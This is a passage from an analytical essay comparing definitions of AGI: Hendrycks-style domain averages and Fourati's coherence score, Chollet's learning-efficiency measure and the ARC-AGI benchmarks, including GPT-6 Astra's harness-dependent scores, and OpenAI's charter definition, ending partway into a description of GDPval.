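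$$M_p = \left(\frac{s_1^p + s_2^p + \dots + s_n^p}{n}\right)^{1/p}$$

The exponent *p* sets how far strengths can offset weaknesses. The formula gives the arithmetic mean at *p* = 1, the geometric mean as *p* approaches 0, and the harmonic mean, which is stricter still, at *p* = −1. As *p* falls further, the result approaches the weakest score. Fourati considers *p* = 1 too lenient and *p* = −1 too harsh, and so averages the results over all values of *p* between them. This average equals the area under the curve of *M* against *p*, divided by the width of that range.

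GPT-5's score falls from 58% at *p* = 1 (Fourati uses the first version's figures) to 50% at *p* = 0.5, 16% at *p* = 0 and almost zero at *p* = −0.5. Its overall coherence score is 24%, compared with 7% for GPT-4. The even system in the example scores 58% at every value of *p*, while the uneven one has an overall score of about 24%, the same as GPT-5.

GPT-5 had a zero among its scores, so its geometric mean should be zero. Fourati's calculation gives 16% because it replaces every zero with a floor of one millionth of the full score, so that the formula still works when *p* is negative. Fourati describes the floor as something like the smallest competence a test could detect, but no realistic test of memory could tell a millionth of human ability from a hundredth. With a floor of one hundredth, GPT-5's geometric mean would be 39% and its coherence score about 36% instead of 24%. The coherence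 score therefore depends heavily on the choice of floor, although only a very generous floor would bring it near 58%.

Fourati also cites GPT-5's score of 10% to 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of abstract visual puzzles, as support, noting that it is closer to 24% than to 58%. This is weak evidence, because ARC-AGI-2 and the coherence score measure different things. GPT-5.5, a later OpenAI model, reached 85% on the same benchmark in 2026. If it still had no long-term memory storage, its coherence score could not have been above about 38%, the score for a system that is perfect in nine domains and gets zero in the tenth.

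That ceiling of 38% also seems too low. A deaf professor would score zero on auditory processing and so at most 38% overall, yet deafness does not make anyone less generally intelligent. A system at 40% in every domain would score higher than the professor. Fourati's argument works for abilities that everything else depends on, which may include long-term memory, but applying it to all ten domains requires a reason to think that each is essential in this way.

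It also isn't clear at what level of detail to apply the stricter averages. GPT-5 got 7 of the 10 points for reasoning, but none for adaptation (working out a hidden sorting rule from feedback). When Fourati applies a weighted geometric mean within the domain, the reasoning score falls from 70% to 19%. Auditory processing falls from 60% to nearly zero, partly because GPT-5 got no points for rhythm. If the list of sub-skills is long enough, almost any system and many people will score zero on at least one.

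Hendrycks and colleagues had already conceded the basic point. They say that a system with a score of 90% and no memory storage would be functionally impaired by a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the full profile of domain scores along with the total. The choice of average doesn't affect whether a system is AGI by their definition, because no domain can score above 100%, so each of these averages reaches 100% only when all ten domains do. It does affect how far an unfinished system appears to be from AGI, and whether it meets a lower threshold such as Khoja's 95%. With the arithmetic mean, a system could pass 95% with little more than 50% for memory storage if it scored 100% in every other domain.

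The choice of average could matter more for developers. Fourati simulates a successor to GPT-5 that is identical except for a memory-storage score of 30%. Its arithmetic mean rises by only 3 points, to 61%, while its geometric mean rises from 16% to 55%. A company that wanted a better coherence score would therefore work on memory first, whereas one that wanted a better arithmetic mean could gain as much by improving speed instead.

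### Whether machine abilities divide up in the same way

CHC theory's broad abilities describe real patterns in how people's test scores differ, but a language model's successes and failures may not follow the same patterns. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, compare giving human tests to a model with putting a heart rate monitor on a robot arm, where the monitor may show a number even though the robot has no pulse. Olawale Salaudeen co-wrote both that paper and *A Definition of AGI*.

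They argue that researchers must first show measurement invariance, which means that people or systems with the same true level of an ability have the same chances of getting each score, whichever group they belong to. If a memory test score means one thing for a person and another for a model, comparing their scores doesn't tell us which has the better memory.

Much of the direct evidence against invariance comes from personality tests. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) recounts that when researchers gave one to language models, the models tended to agree with both a statement and its opposite, and their answers did not group into the five traits that appear in human answers. This shows that a human structure can fail to carry over to models, but agreeing with everything is less of a problem for a test with right answers than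 for a questionnaire.

As with people, a general factor accounts for much of the variation in models' scores on tests of ability. Krakauer analyzed 19 models on five benchmarks and found that a single factor accounted for 90% of the variation, much more than *g* does in people. An earlier study of 591 models by Ilić and Gignac found about 66%. But a strong general factor is easy to get from a sample of models, since newer ones are better at nearly everything and many have learned from the same text. Krakauer also found that the factor weakened, from 92% of the variation among models of 2023 and early 2024 to 64% among those released from September 2024 onwards, although the later group contained only four models. Even a strong general factor wouldn't show that machine abilities divide into the ten domains underneath it.

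A defender of the definition can reply that it does not depend on how abilities are organized inside the machine. If AGI means being able to do what a well-educated adult can do, then a list of what such adults can do is the right thing to test against. An examiner can likewise mark a translation without knowing how the translator's mind works. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) distinguishes between using a score as a description, as a measure and as a predictor. A score used as a description reports how the system did on these tasks, and its accuracy depends mostly on careful sampling and marking. Claiming that the score measures an underlying ability, or predicts what the system will do elsewhere, requires further evidence.

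The reply adequately defends the list as a description. But Hendrycks and colleagues say they are also investigating whether AI systems have the same underlying narrow abilities as people. That requires evidence of invariance, which the two profiles they published cannot provide. Without that evidence, Mitchell's warning about interpreting a machine's score like a person's applies, and testers should use far more tasks per domain than a psychologist would.

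### Tools that stand in for a missing ability

A system can also pass a test by using a strength to cover for a weakness, which Hendrycks and colleagues call a "capability contortion". For example, a model with no long-term memory can reread a whole project in its context window each time, and a model that remembers facts unreliably can look them up with a search engine. In a demonstration, the first model may seem to remember the project, and the second may seem to know the facts.

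One answer is that it doesn't matter, because people also keep diaries and look things up, and we don't usually consider them less intelligent for it. Burnell and colleagues likewise prefer to test a model together with its harness. If software that takes notes can describe what happened in last weekend's film, it has answered the definition's example question.

Hendrycks and colleagues reply that these substitutes fail when the work gets longer. Rereading everything takes a lot of time and computing power, and it can overload the model's attention. They do not expect it to work for tasks that require days or weeks of context. Search retrieves stored facts, but they argue that it cannot replace a memory that changes with experience. However, they suggest that an add-on module that keeps adjusting the model's weights could count as long-term memory.

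This is partly a prediction about engineering, and the tools have improved since 2025. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on unfamiliar game-like environments when the harness discarded its reasoning after every move, and 99.9% when the harness kept it. That memory spans only one game, much less than the weeks Hendrycks and colleagues have in mind. But if a note-taking system could learn a job over several months as well as a new employee does, it would be hard to justify still scoring its memory storage at zero just because its weights had not changed.

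## François Chollet: learning any skill as efficiently as a human

The AI researcher François Chollet is behind the best-known definition of AGI based on learning efficiency. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit he founded with the entrepreneur Mike Knoop, defines AGI in its technical paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) as the ability to learn everything that people can learn, "as efficiently as a human can". If a note-taking system learned a job as well as a new employee, Chollet would also ask how much practice each had needed. The foundation runs the ARC-AGI benchmarks, which are meant to show how far AI still is from learning this efficiently across everything people can learn.

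### Skill that developers can buy

Chollet (2019) made the case for this definition in *On the Measure of Intelligence*. Developers can raise a system's skill at a fixed task by writing their own knowledge into it or by training it on more examples. With enough of either, they can "buy" as much skill as they like, as ARC Prize puts it, which hides how well the system would cope with something new. At the extreme, a program that stored the right move for every position in a board game would play perfectly without having learned anything.

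People aren't born knowing chess openings and don't live long enough to play a hundred million games, so a person who plays well must have learned a lot from fairly little experience. This is why we take chess skill as a sign of intelligence in people. The same skill in a machine is much weaker evidence of intelligence until we know how much built-in knowledge and training produced it.

Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills over a range of tasks, given its priors, its experience and the generalization difficulty of the tasks. Priors are what the system knows about a task before it starts, and experience is the relevant information it receives while learning. Generalization difficulty is how far the test departs from what the system's training and built-in knowledge prepared it for.

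He expresses all of these as amounts of information. For any task there is a shortest computer program that performs it at the required level. Call this program the solution, $S$, and its length in bits $H(S)$. Then $H(S \mid x)$ is the number of bits that someone who already has $x$ would still need. Let $A_0$ be the system before it starts learning, $A_t$ the system at step $t$, and $d_t$ the data it receives at that step. In slightly simplified notation, priors ($P$), experience ($E$) and generalization difficulty ($GD$) are

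$$P = \frac{H(S) - H(S \mid A_0)}{H(S)}$$

$$E = \frac{1}{H(S)} \sum_t \left[ H(S \mid A_t) - H(S \mid A_t, d_t) \right]$$

$$GD = \frac{H(S \mid S_{\text{train}}, A_0)}{H(S)}$$

where $S_{\text{train}}$ is the shortest program that does as well as possible on the training examples. If that program also works in the test, $GD$ is zero. The sum in the second line penalizes slow learners, because information that a system fails to absorb counts again the next time it appears.

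The intelligence of the system is then

$$I = \operatorname*{Avg}_{T} \left[ w_T \, \theta_T \sum_{C} p_C \, \frac{GD}{P + E} \right]$$

Here $\theta_T$ is the level of skill on task $T$, $w_T$ is the weight given to that task, and the inner sum covers the possible courses of training $C$, each with probability $p_C$. Skill still matters, since a system that learns instantly but reaches no useful level of skill scores zero, but the formula divides by everything the developers supplied.

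Nobody can calculate this number for a real system, because no general method exists for finding the shortest program. In practice, it helps test designers identify what a fair test has to control. Chollet also restricts comparisons to systems with similar priors, so a test that compares machines with people should rely only on knowledge that people have too.

### The better player that learns worse

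Suppose two programs, Ledger and Sapling, learn the same board game from the same practice material. For both, the solution is 1,000 bits long, the task has a weight of 1, and there is only one course of training.

| | Ledger | Sapling |
|---|---|---|
| Skill reached | 90% | 60% |
| Built-in knowledge of the game | 600 bits | 100 bits |
| New information in the practice material | 200 bits, repeated seven times | 400 bits, once |
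| Left to work out | 200 bits | 500 bits |
| $P$, $E$ and $GD$ | 0.6, 1.4 and 0.2 | 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5 |
| Skill × $GD$ / ($P$ + $E$) | 0.09 | 0.60 |

Ledger would beat Sapling in nearly any contest, but Sapling scores more than six times as high on Chollet's measure because it had little help, needed to see everything only once and worked out half of the solution itself. Sapling would probably do better than Ledger at a new game that Ledger's developers had never heard of.

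The dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that efficient learning is a manifestation of intelligence but doubts that the broad everyday notion reduces to it. That doubt seems right. Most people would consider an elderly judge intelligent if he reasoned superbly about the law but was hopeless with new software, yet Chollet's measure would count only how efficiently he once learned the law. The objection is less damaging to a definition of AGI, because a machine that has to do unfamiliar things cannot rely only on what it learned long ago.

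An older formula would rank Ledger first. Legg and Marcus Hutter, the inventor of AIXI, proposed it in *Universal Intelligence* (2007):

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

The agent $\pi$ is placed in every environment $\mu$ that a computer could simulate, and $V$ is the total reward it can expect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. $K$ is the length of the shortest program that describes the environment. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, so simple environments dominate the sum. If reward in the board game tracks skill, the game adds 0.9 times its weight to Ledger's score and 0.6 times the same weight to Sapling's.

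Learning speed counts only indirectly in the 2007 formula. Reward accumulates from the first move, so a slow learner misses some of it early on. But the formula doesn't lower an agent's score for relying on built-in knowledge, and Chollet thinks a measure should. He also objects to a universal measure. People are bad at most of the problems a computer could pose, and he thinks generality makes sense only relative to a range of tasks, which for human-like intelligence is the human range. Legg's minimal AGI, with its list of things people typically do, is closer to Chollet's view on this point than the 2007 formula.

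### From grid puzzles to games

Chollet published the first ARC-AGI benchmark with the 2019 paper. Each task shows a few pairs of colored grids, in which the second grid follows from the first by an unstated rule, and the test taker has to apply that rule to a new grid. Every task has a different rule. The tasks require only what psychologists call Core Knowledge, which children acquire before about age four, such as the knowledge that objects persist or that one thing can be inside another. This design keeps test takers' priors roughly equal and limits their experience of each rule to a handful of examples. Two people who tried the private tasks scored 97% and 98%, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026).

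Machines did much worse. The winner of a 2020 competition solved about 20% of the private tasks by brute-force search, and the best entry of 2024 reached 53.5% by continuing to train on each puzzle's examples while solving it. Making language models bigger barely improved scores until developers trained them to reason at length before answering, as OpenAI's o3 did at the end of 2024.

ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept the format but combined several rules in one puzzle, so people took about 300 seconds per task instead of 30. The top competition score that year was 24%. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that the top score reached 91.25% in the December 2026 results, and that four teams passed the 85% mark ARC Prize had set for its main prize. The winning system had no internet access, according to its makers' press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen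 KI ARC Prize*.

Some of the progress on these puzzles may come from heavy training on similar ones rather than from more efficient learning. A developer can have a model invent similar puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the successful reasoning, millions of times over. ARC Prize believes that something like this happened with the leading models, deliberately or not. Its best evidence comes from Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The prompt contained only grids of numbers and did not mention ARC-AGI, yet the model's reasoning referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, which matches the benchmark's color code.

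### ARC-AGI-3: games without instructions

The third benchmark, which ARC Prize released on March 25, 2026, replaces the puzzles with 135 short video games. ARC Prize's launch post, *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026), emphasizes that the games come with no instructions, rules or stated goals. A player has to find out what the controls do, what the on-screen objects are for and what counts as winning.

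The screen is a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colors. Depending on the game, a player can use up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing happens between turns, so quick reflexes don't help. The first level is an easy tutorial, and later levels combine mechanics from earlier ones.

Several design rules are meant to keep built-in knowledge out. The games contain no letters, numbers, recognizable pictures or conventions such as green for "go", and the designers tried to avoid resemblances to existing games. They also tested how different the games were from each other. Two games were probably too similar if one program could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate solutions combined. Beyond the tutorial, a player pressing keys at random should win a level less than once in 10,000 tries.

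Only 25 of the games are public. ARC Prize uses 55 others to test commercial models and keeps the remaining 55 for its competition. The private games are harder and deliberately use different mechanics, so that practice on the public ones is of limited use.

Members of the public tested candidate games at a center in San Francisco. *ARC-AGI-3* reports 486 participants and 2,893 attempts at 414 games, while ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* counts 458 participants. Each received more than $100 for a 90-minute session and $5 for each game solved. No one saw the same game twice, and about ten people tried each game. A game entered the benchmark only if at least two of those people completed every level without help.

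ARC Prize's slogan "Humans score 100%" describes the panel of players as a whole, and a typical individual would not reach that score. In the published results for the 25 public games, which are the easier ones, players completed 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. In 15 of those games, fewer than half of the players finished. ARC Prize credits humans with the panel's combined result, much as Hassabis credits the human brain with the achievements of a few people.

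### How the score works

A system's score depends on how many levels it completes and on its action efficiency, or how few actions it takes compared with people. Accounts of the rule differ, partly because ARC Prize changed it a few weeks after the launch. At first the baseline was the second-best of ten first-time players, The Decoder reported. In April 2026 ARC Prize switched to the median player, because a single lucky run could set an unreasonable standard. The April version of the technical paper and ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* both use the "upper median", so the third-best player sets the baseline whether four or five people complete a level.

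Efficiency is squared. If the baseline for a level is $h$ actions and the system takes $a$, the level score is

$$\left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

A system that takes twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25%, not the 50% a simple ratio would give. The squaring is meant to penalize systems that try everything until something works. The choice of baseline also affects the score. Suppose four people finish a level in 12, 15, 20 and 24 actions, and a model takes 20. The model scores 100% under the current rule but would have scored 56% under the launch rule.

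Later levels count for more, with weights of 1 for the first level, 2 for the second and so on. Take a five-level game in which a model equals the baseline on the first two levels, needs twice as many actions on the next two and never finishes the fifth. Its score is

$$\frac{1 \times 1 + 2 \times 1 + 3 \times 0.25 + 4 \times 0.25 + 5 \times 0}{15} = 31.7\%$$

Without the squaring, the score would be 43.3%. The model could not have scored more than 66.7% however fast it had been, because finishing four of the five levels earns at most 10 of the 15 points. To save money, ARC Prize also ends a level once a model has used five times as many actions as the median human.

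A model that beats the baseline can earn up to 115% on a level, although no game can score above 100%. (The equation in the technical paper applies the limit before squaring, which would allow 132%, but the paper's text and the documentation both give 115%.) Extra credit on some levels can make up for lower scores on others, so a model can get a perfect total without matching human efficiency on every level, although ARC Prize has described a perfect total as requiring this.

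The baseline is also stricter than "median human" suggests, because it is the median only of people who completed the level. On a late level of a hard game, that may be two or three players out of ten.

### From below 1% to 99.9% in six months

At launch, the best frontier model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.4%, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 0.2% and xAI's Grok 4.20 0.1%. Two newer models, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, still scored below 1% when ARC Prize analyzed their errors, according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*. GPT-5.6 Sol later scored 7.8%.

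GPT-6 Astra followed in September and reached 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the full results for the 55 semi-private games, with the cost of each run (rounded here to the nearest $100):

| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, provider adapter | Cost, standard harness | Cost, provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
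| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

In the run that scored 98.6%, which used the adapter and maximum effort, Astra took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected even an AI that could finish the games to need many more actions than people. Instead, the results were closer to all or nothing, and a leading model that has grasped how a game works generally needs about as many actions as a person, or fewer.

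Astra's notes give some idea of how it did this. It used its own compact shorthand to record the positions of objects in a game, the rules it had inferred and the order of the moves it planned.

The newest scores are from December. Faisal reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with the adapter and 70.3% with the standard harness, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5% and 49.8%, respectively. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score with the standard harness, at 81.2%. The winner of the separate competition for open-source systems scored 72.56%.

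### The dispute over the harness

Both sets of scores come from the same model, but the two setups retain different information. The standard harness gives every company's model the same bare interface and carries over only the model's visible replies. The provider adapter uses OpenAI's own tools to carry over the hidden reasoning as well, and to condense it when the game gets long.

Memory mattered more than reasoning effort. With the adapter and no extra reasoning, Astra scored 34 points more than with the standard harness and maximum effort. The adapter also cost less, presumably because the model did not have to work out the same things again on every turn. A similar cause may explain the odd result that "none" beats "low" with the standard harness. A model that does no hidden reasoning has to reason in its visible reply, which is kept between turns, while hidden reasoning is not.

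TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* objected to how OpenAI and the press presented the results. OpenAI had presented the higher score along with its claim of an "AGI era", and many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. On the standard harness, which Sol had used, Astra scored 62.7%, still an enormous jump.

It is less clear which of Astra's two scores is more relevant to AGI. ARC Prize thinks that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the standard harness, and it originally planned to publish official scores only for that harness. It was concerned that people can build their own understanding of the games into a harness. It had hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games and then tested these harnesses on the other games. One harness, from Duke University, raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from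 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game but left it at 0% on another, evidently because the human insight in the harness suited only some of the games.

OpenAI's adapter doesn't fit that description. It contains no advice about games, any developer can use the features it relies on, and it brought Astra close to 100% on private games that its designers had not seen. Human testers also remembered their thinking from one move to the next, whereas Astra with the standard harness is like a player who loses all memory after each move and has to rely on a note. Writing good notes is useful, and Claude Fable 5.2 seems to be better at it, but no human tester had to demonstrate that ability. The adapter result is therefore fairer for comparing Astra with people, while the standard result is better for comparing companies' models with each other.

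That conclusion has limits. ARC Prize also tested Astra in a third harness, PRO-LONG, which let it write and run code. Astra built maze solvers, models of moving guards and small libraries for particular games. People in the San Francisco tests had no such tools, and ARC Prize rightly treats the PRO-LONG results as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

### What an action count leaves out

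Action efficiency is a good measure of the experience a system needs within a new game, which is one term in Chollet's formula. It does not measure the system's priors, which are also in the formula's denominator.

Suppose a person finishes a game in 60 actions and a model in 30. The model is twice as good by action efficiency. But suppose the person started with 20% of the solution, got 40% from playing and worked out the remaining 40%, while the model started with 70%, got 20% from playing and worked out 10%. At equal skill, the person's ratio is 0.4 / 0.6, or 0.67, and the model's is 0.1 / 0.9, or 0.11. The model needed half the experience in the game but learned only a sixth as efficiently. These numbers are invented, and no one knows the real ones.

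ARC Prize tries to make the games so unfamiliar that prior knowledge hardly helps. If that works, the person and the model both start with little more than Core Knowledge, and it is fair to compare how many actions each takes. The design rules and the private games make this plausible. But adults also bring a lot of experience to the test, often including years of playing video games.

However, a model may be able to learn a general skill of exploring grid games, even if each game is new. A company could generate thousands of games in the same style and train a model to probe the controls, guess the goal and keep track of the state. ARC Prize calls this domain-specific overfitting and wants to exclude systems trained this way, but it tests commercial models from the outside and cannot see how they were trained. Its analysis of Astra presents no evidence that OpenAI did this. The score does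 not rule it out, since either a better ability to learn or training on similar games could explain a rise from under 1% to 62.7% within months.

Systems without pretraining avoid this problem. CompressARC, a network with only 76,000 parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns), starts from random values and trains only on the puzzle it has to solve. It got 20% on ARC-AGI-1, taking around 20 minutes per puzzle on a single graphics card. Its skill is low, but it needed very little data to reach it. By Chollet's measure, it might therefore do well against far larger models, even those that rank above it on the leaderboard.

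The other omission is computing power. *ARC-AGI-3* describes action efficiency as a single measure that covers data, time, computing power and risk. It covers data from the game, and it covers risk insofar as fewer moves mean fewer chances to fail. It cannot cover computing power, because reasoning steps and tool calls do not count as actions. A model that searches a million possibilities before each move gets the same score as one that makes the same moves without searching. Chollet's 2019 formula also omits computing power, so the gap is in the definition as well as the test.

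Cost gives a rough idea of the gap between Astra and human testers. Astra's 99.9% run cost about $340 per game, while a human tester cost roughly $13 per attempt before bonuses. Most of the $13 pays for the tester's time. ARC Prize estimates that electricity equivalent to the brain's energy use would cost less than a tenth of a cent per game. Computing prices tend to fall, so if the definition of AGI depended on them, a price cut could make a system qualify without any change to the system. But "as efficiently as a human" is incomplete unless it specifies a resource, and Astra has passed the human baseline on these games by the resource ARC Prize chose.

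### Why ARC Prize does not call Astra AGI

ARC Prize accepts that Astra has matched and surpassed people in action efficiency and calls the result a major milestone, but says it is "not claiming that it is AGI". Knoop wrote that the evidence for that claim was lacking.

Its main reason is that the test is narrow. The games have a fixed format and definite goals, and their rules never involve chance. Most of what people learn is messier. A new nurse or shop manager has to cope with other people, incomplete information and shifting goals, often over months. ARC Prize's definition refers to any skill a human can acquire, and the 55 small games test a tiny part of that. The foundation had also said at launch that a top score would not prove AGI.

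Critics could reply that ARC Prize was less cautious when the results went the other way. When it published its human data in the spring, with models still scoring near zero, it wrote, "We do not yet have AGI. This dataset is the receipt." But there is a good reason to treat the same games as decisive then and not in September. If AGI must be able to learn *any* skill that people can, one simple game that people can learn and a machine cannot is enough to show that the machine is not AGI, while no number of successes can prove that it is.

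This reasoning leaves the definition without a fixed threshold for AGI. ARC Prize describes its benchmarks as measuring the "residual gap" between AI and human-level AGI, and replaces each one when models have solved it. Under this approach, AGI arrives when nobody can devise another test that people pass and machines fail, and the only evidence of its arrival would be repeated failures to devise one.

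According to Faisal, ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027, with tasks that require genuinely new ideas. The earlier benchmarks were persuasive largely because ordinary people found them easy. If the new one requires inventions that few people could produce, a machine's failure would be weaker evidence of whether it learns like a typical human, and the test would come closer to comparing machines with the rare minds in Hassabis's definition.

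## OpenAI's charter: outperforming humans at most economically valuable work

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This is the best-known task-automation definition, and it applies regardless of how a system acquired its skills. The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018) reported the definition that April.

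The charter defines AGI in an aside in its mission statement and gives no test for it, but one of the charter's promises depends on the definition. OpenAI promises to stop competing with another project and start helping it if that project takes safety seriously and comes close to building AGI first. The typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years", which nobody can estimate without knowing what counts as success. The definition also became part of OpenAI's contract with Microsoft.

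The idea of judging machines by the work they can do predates the charter. In 2005 the AI researcher Nils Nilsson proposed an "employment test" in *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!* A program would pass if it could do the jobs that people ordinarily do for pay, and the share of those jobs that machines could do acceptably would measure progress toward human-level AI. Doing a job acceptably is a lower standard than outperforming humans at it. Nilsson wanted one educable system that could learn any of thousands of jobs, rather than a special-purpose program for each. The charter uses the plural "systems", which leaves open whether one system must do most of the work or several specialized ones could share it.

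### "Highly autonomous" and "outperform"

The word "autonomous" excludes tools such as spreadsheets, which add faster and more accurately than any accountant but need the accountant to decide what to add. It is less clear how much independence "highly" requires. A system might only have to finish an assigned task without help, or it might have to do a whole job, which includes noticing what needs doing and asking for missing information.

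In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Wharton professor Ethan Mollick describes a test that falls somewhere between the two. He told Claude Fable 5.2 to start a business that would earn at least $20,000 a year and take no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. The model screened 22 ideas and chose a service that tells equipment salespeople about planned park and water projects before bidding opens. It then read the public agendas of 201 city and county governments to write the first issues. The model did a lot of independent work from a single instruction, though Mollick set the goal.

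OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* describes "deciding what is worth doing" as a key long-term role for people. Companies pay executives and product managers well to do this, so it is economically valuable work. People might keep the role because they are better at it, in which case it belongs to the minority of work at which an AGI need not outperform them. But if they keep it because they prefer to stay in charge, a system could be better at it and meet the charter's definition while people still hold the role.

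OpenAI's charter doesn't specify which humans a system must outperform or how to measure performance. Suppose a translator takes two days over a contract, charges $600 and makes one small error, while a system takes a minute, costs $2 and makes three. The system is faster and cheaper but less accurate, so whether it outperforms the translator depends on the measure. Interpretations of "humans" also differ. Morris and colleagues placed OpenAI's threshold at the Exceptional level of their grid, the 99th percentile of skilled adults, but on an ordinary reading a system outperforms people at bookkeeping if it does better than the typical bookkeeper.

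It is also unclear what tools the bookkeeper may use. Many professionals now work with AI. If the human in the comparison can use the same model, the system has to outperform a person working with a copy of it, and that standard would rise with every new release.

### Most of which work?

"Most" presumably means more than half, but half of the hours people work and half of the wages they earn are different things. Take an invented economy with three kinds of work:

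| Kind of work | Share of hours | Share of wages |
|---|---|---|
| Clerical | 55% | 35% |
| Professional | 15% | 45% |
| Manual | 30% | 20% |

A system that outperforms people only at clerical work meets the definition if work is measured by hours (55%), but not if it is measured by wages (35%). A system that outperforms people at professional and manual work, but not at clerical work, meets it only by wages, with 65% of wages and 45% of hours. Hours measure how much of people's working time a system could take over. Wages are closer to what "economically valuable" suggests, but they also reflect how scarce a skill is, and a capable machine would change that scarcity.

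The charter does not mention physical work, so on a plain reading that work counts. A system with no body can still qualify without doing manual work if it outperforms humans at enough other work. In the invented economy, clerical and professional work receives 80% of wages, and the system would need to cover 50 of those 80 percentage points, or 62.5% of that pay. If manual work were excluded, it would need to cover only half of that pay. The clerical system would still fall short, covering 44% of the remaining wages.

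Unpaid work is a harder case. Looking after a child or an elderly parent has economic value, since families who can't do it themselves often pay somebody else, and the charter's wording is "valuable" rather than "paid". If people in the invented economy do 40 hours of unpaid work for every 100 paid hours, counting the unpaid hours lowers the clerical system's share from 55% to 39%, so it also fails when measured by hours.

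The charter doesn't date its list of work either. If the list is fixed at 1800, when most people farmed, modern farm machinery comes close to doing most of the work, and the tractor is excluded mainly by the word "autonomous". If the list is updated as the labor market changes, people whose tasks a machine takes over move to tasks it can't do, and the machine's share of the work people still do for pay falls again. If every clerk in the example retrained for professional or manual work, the system that had replaced them would outperform people at none of the jobs they still had.

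Wages have a similar flaw as a measure. If competition from the system merely halved clerical pay, clerical work would fall from 35% of total wages to 21%, and the system would seem further from AGI just after proving its economic value. Using wages from before the system arrived avoids this problem.

A system that could learn new jobs as fast as people invented them would pass on either list. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, argue that an AI that could do all of today's remote work "without overfitting" would probably have the general cognitive skills to do tomorrow's as well. They contrast it with the electronic calculator, which replaced people who calculated by hand but couldn't do the jobs they moved on to. Their argument seems plausible, but a developer could also train a system on one occupation after another until it covered the present list, and that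 system might be as incapable of new jobs as the calculator. Chollet's distinction between having skills and acquiring them therefore does matter to the charter if the list can change.

### How OpenAI has reworded it

OpenAI has departed from the charter's wording. OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* describes AGI as AI systems that are "generally smarter than humans", and Sam Altman used the same phrase in 2023 in OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*. The Next Web had already summed up the charter in 2018 as a plan to make machines smarter than people.

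Defining AGI as AI that is generally smarter than humans differs from the charter's definition because it leaves out work, autonomy and the word "most". A system that only gave advice could be generally smarter than humans without being highly autonomous. A large collection of simple, reliable programs might do most jobs better than people without being generally smarter than them.

Altman has also described a lower standard. In a 2022 conversation with the investor Reid Hoffman, he compared AGI to a median human you could hire as a remote co-worker. Such a co-worker would match an ordinary person rather than outperform one, and would do all its work on a computer. In 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also described AGI in terms of computer work.

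Restricting the definition to computer work excludes more than manual labor. Mollick's working definition of AGI is an AI as good as most experts at most intellectual tasks that can be done with a computer. Mollick points out that this leaves out most actual jobs, because they involve more than using a computer. A nurse writes notes on a computer and a building manager orders parts on one, but being able to do those tasks is not enough to do either job. Mollick considers Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI by this narrower definition.

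This is also where systems are improving fastest, among the kinds of work the charter covers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests whether a model can operate ordinary software, at roughly 40 minutes per task. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes.

By April 2026 the charter seemed to matter less to the company. Altman published a new set of principles that month, and heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) interprets them as a shift from future AGI to present concerns. In *Our principles*, OpenAI also promises to be open about changes in its position. Neither the old definition nor the newer phrases provide a way to test a system, so the evidence has to come from benchmarks that measure how well AI does people's work.

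### GDPval: professionals choose the better piece of work

OpenAI built one of these benchmarks itself, *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). It covers 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses and software developers, from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US gross domestic product. These are the occupations with the largest total wages in each sector among those done mostly on a computer, meaning that at least 60% of their tasks, weighted by importance and frequency, are digital.

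Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. Each consists of a request, often with reference files, and the finished product, such as a slide deck, a spreadsheet or an engineering drawing. The tasks take a professional about seven hours on average, and a few take weeks.

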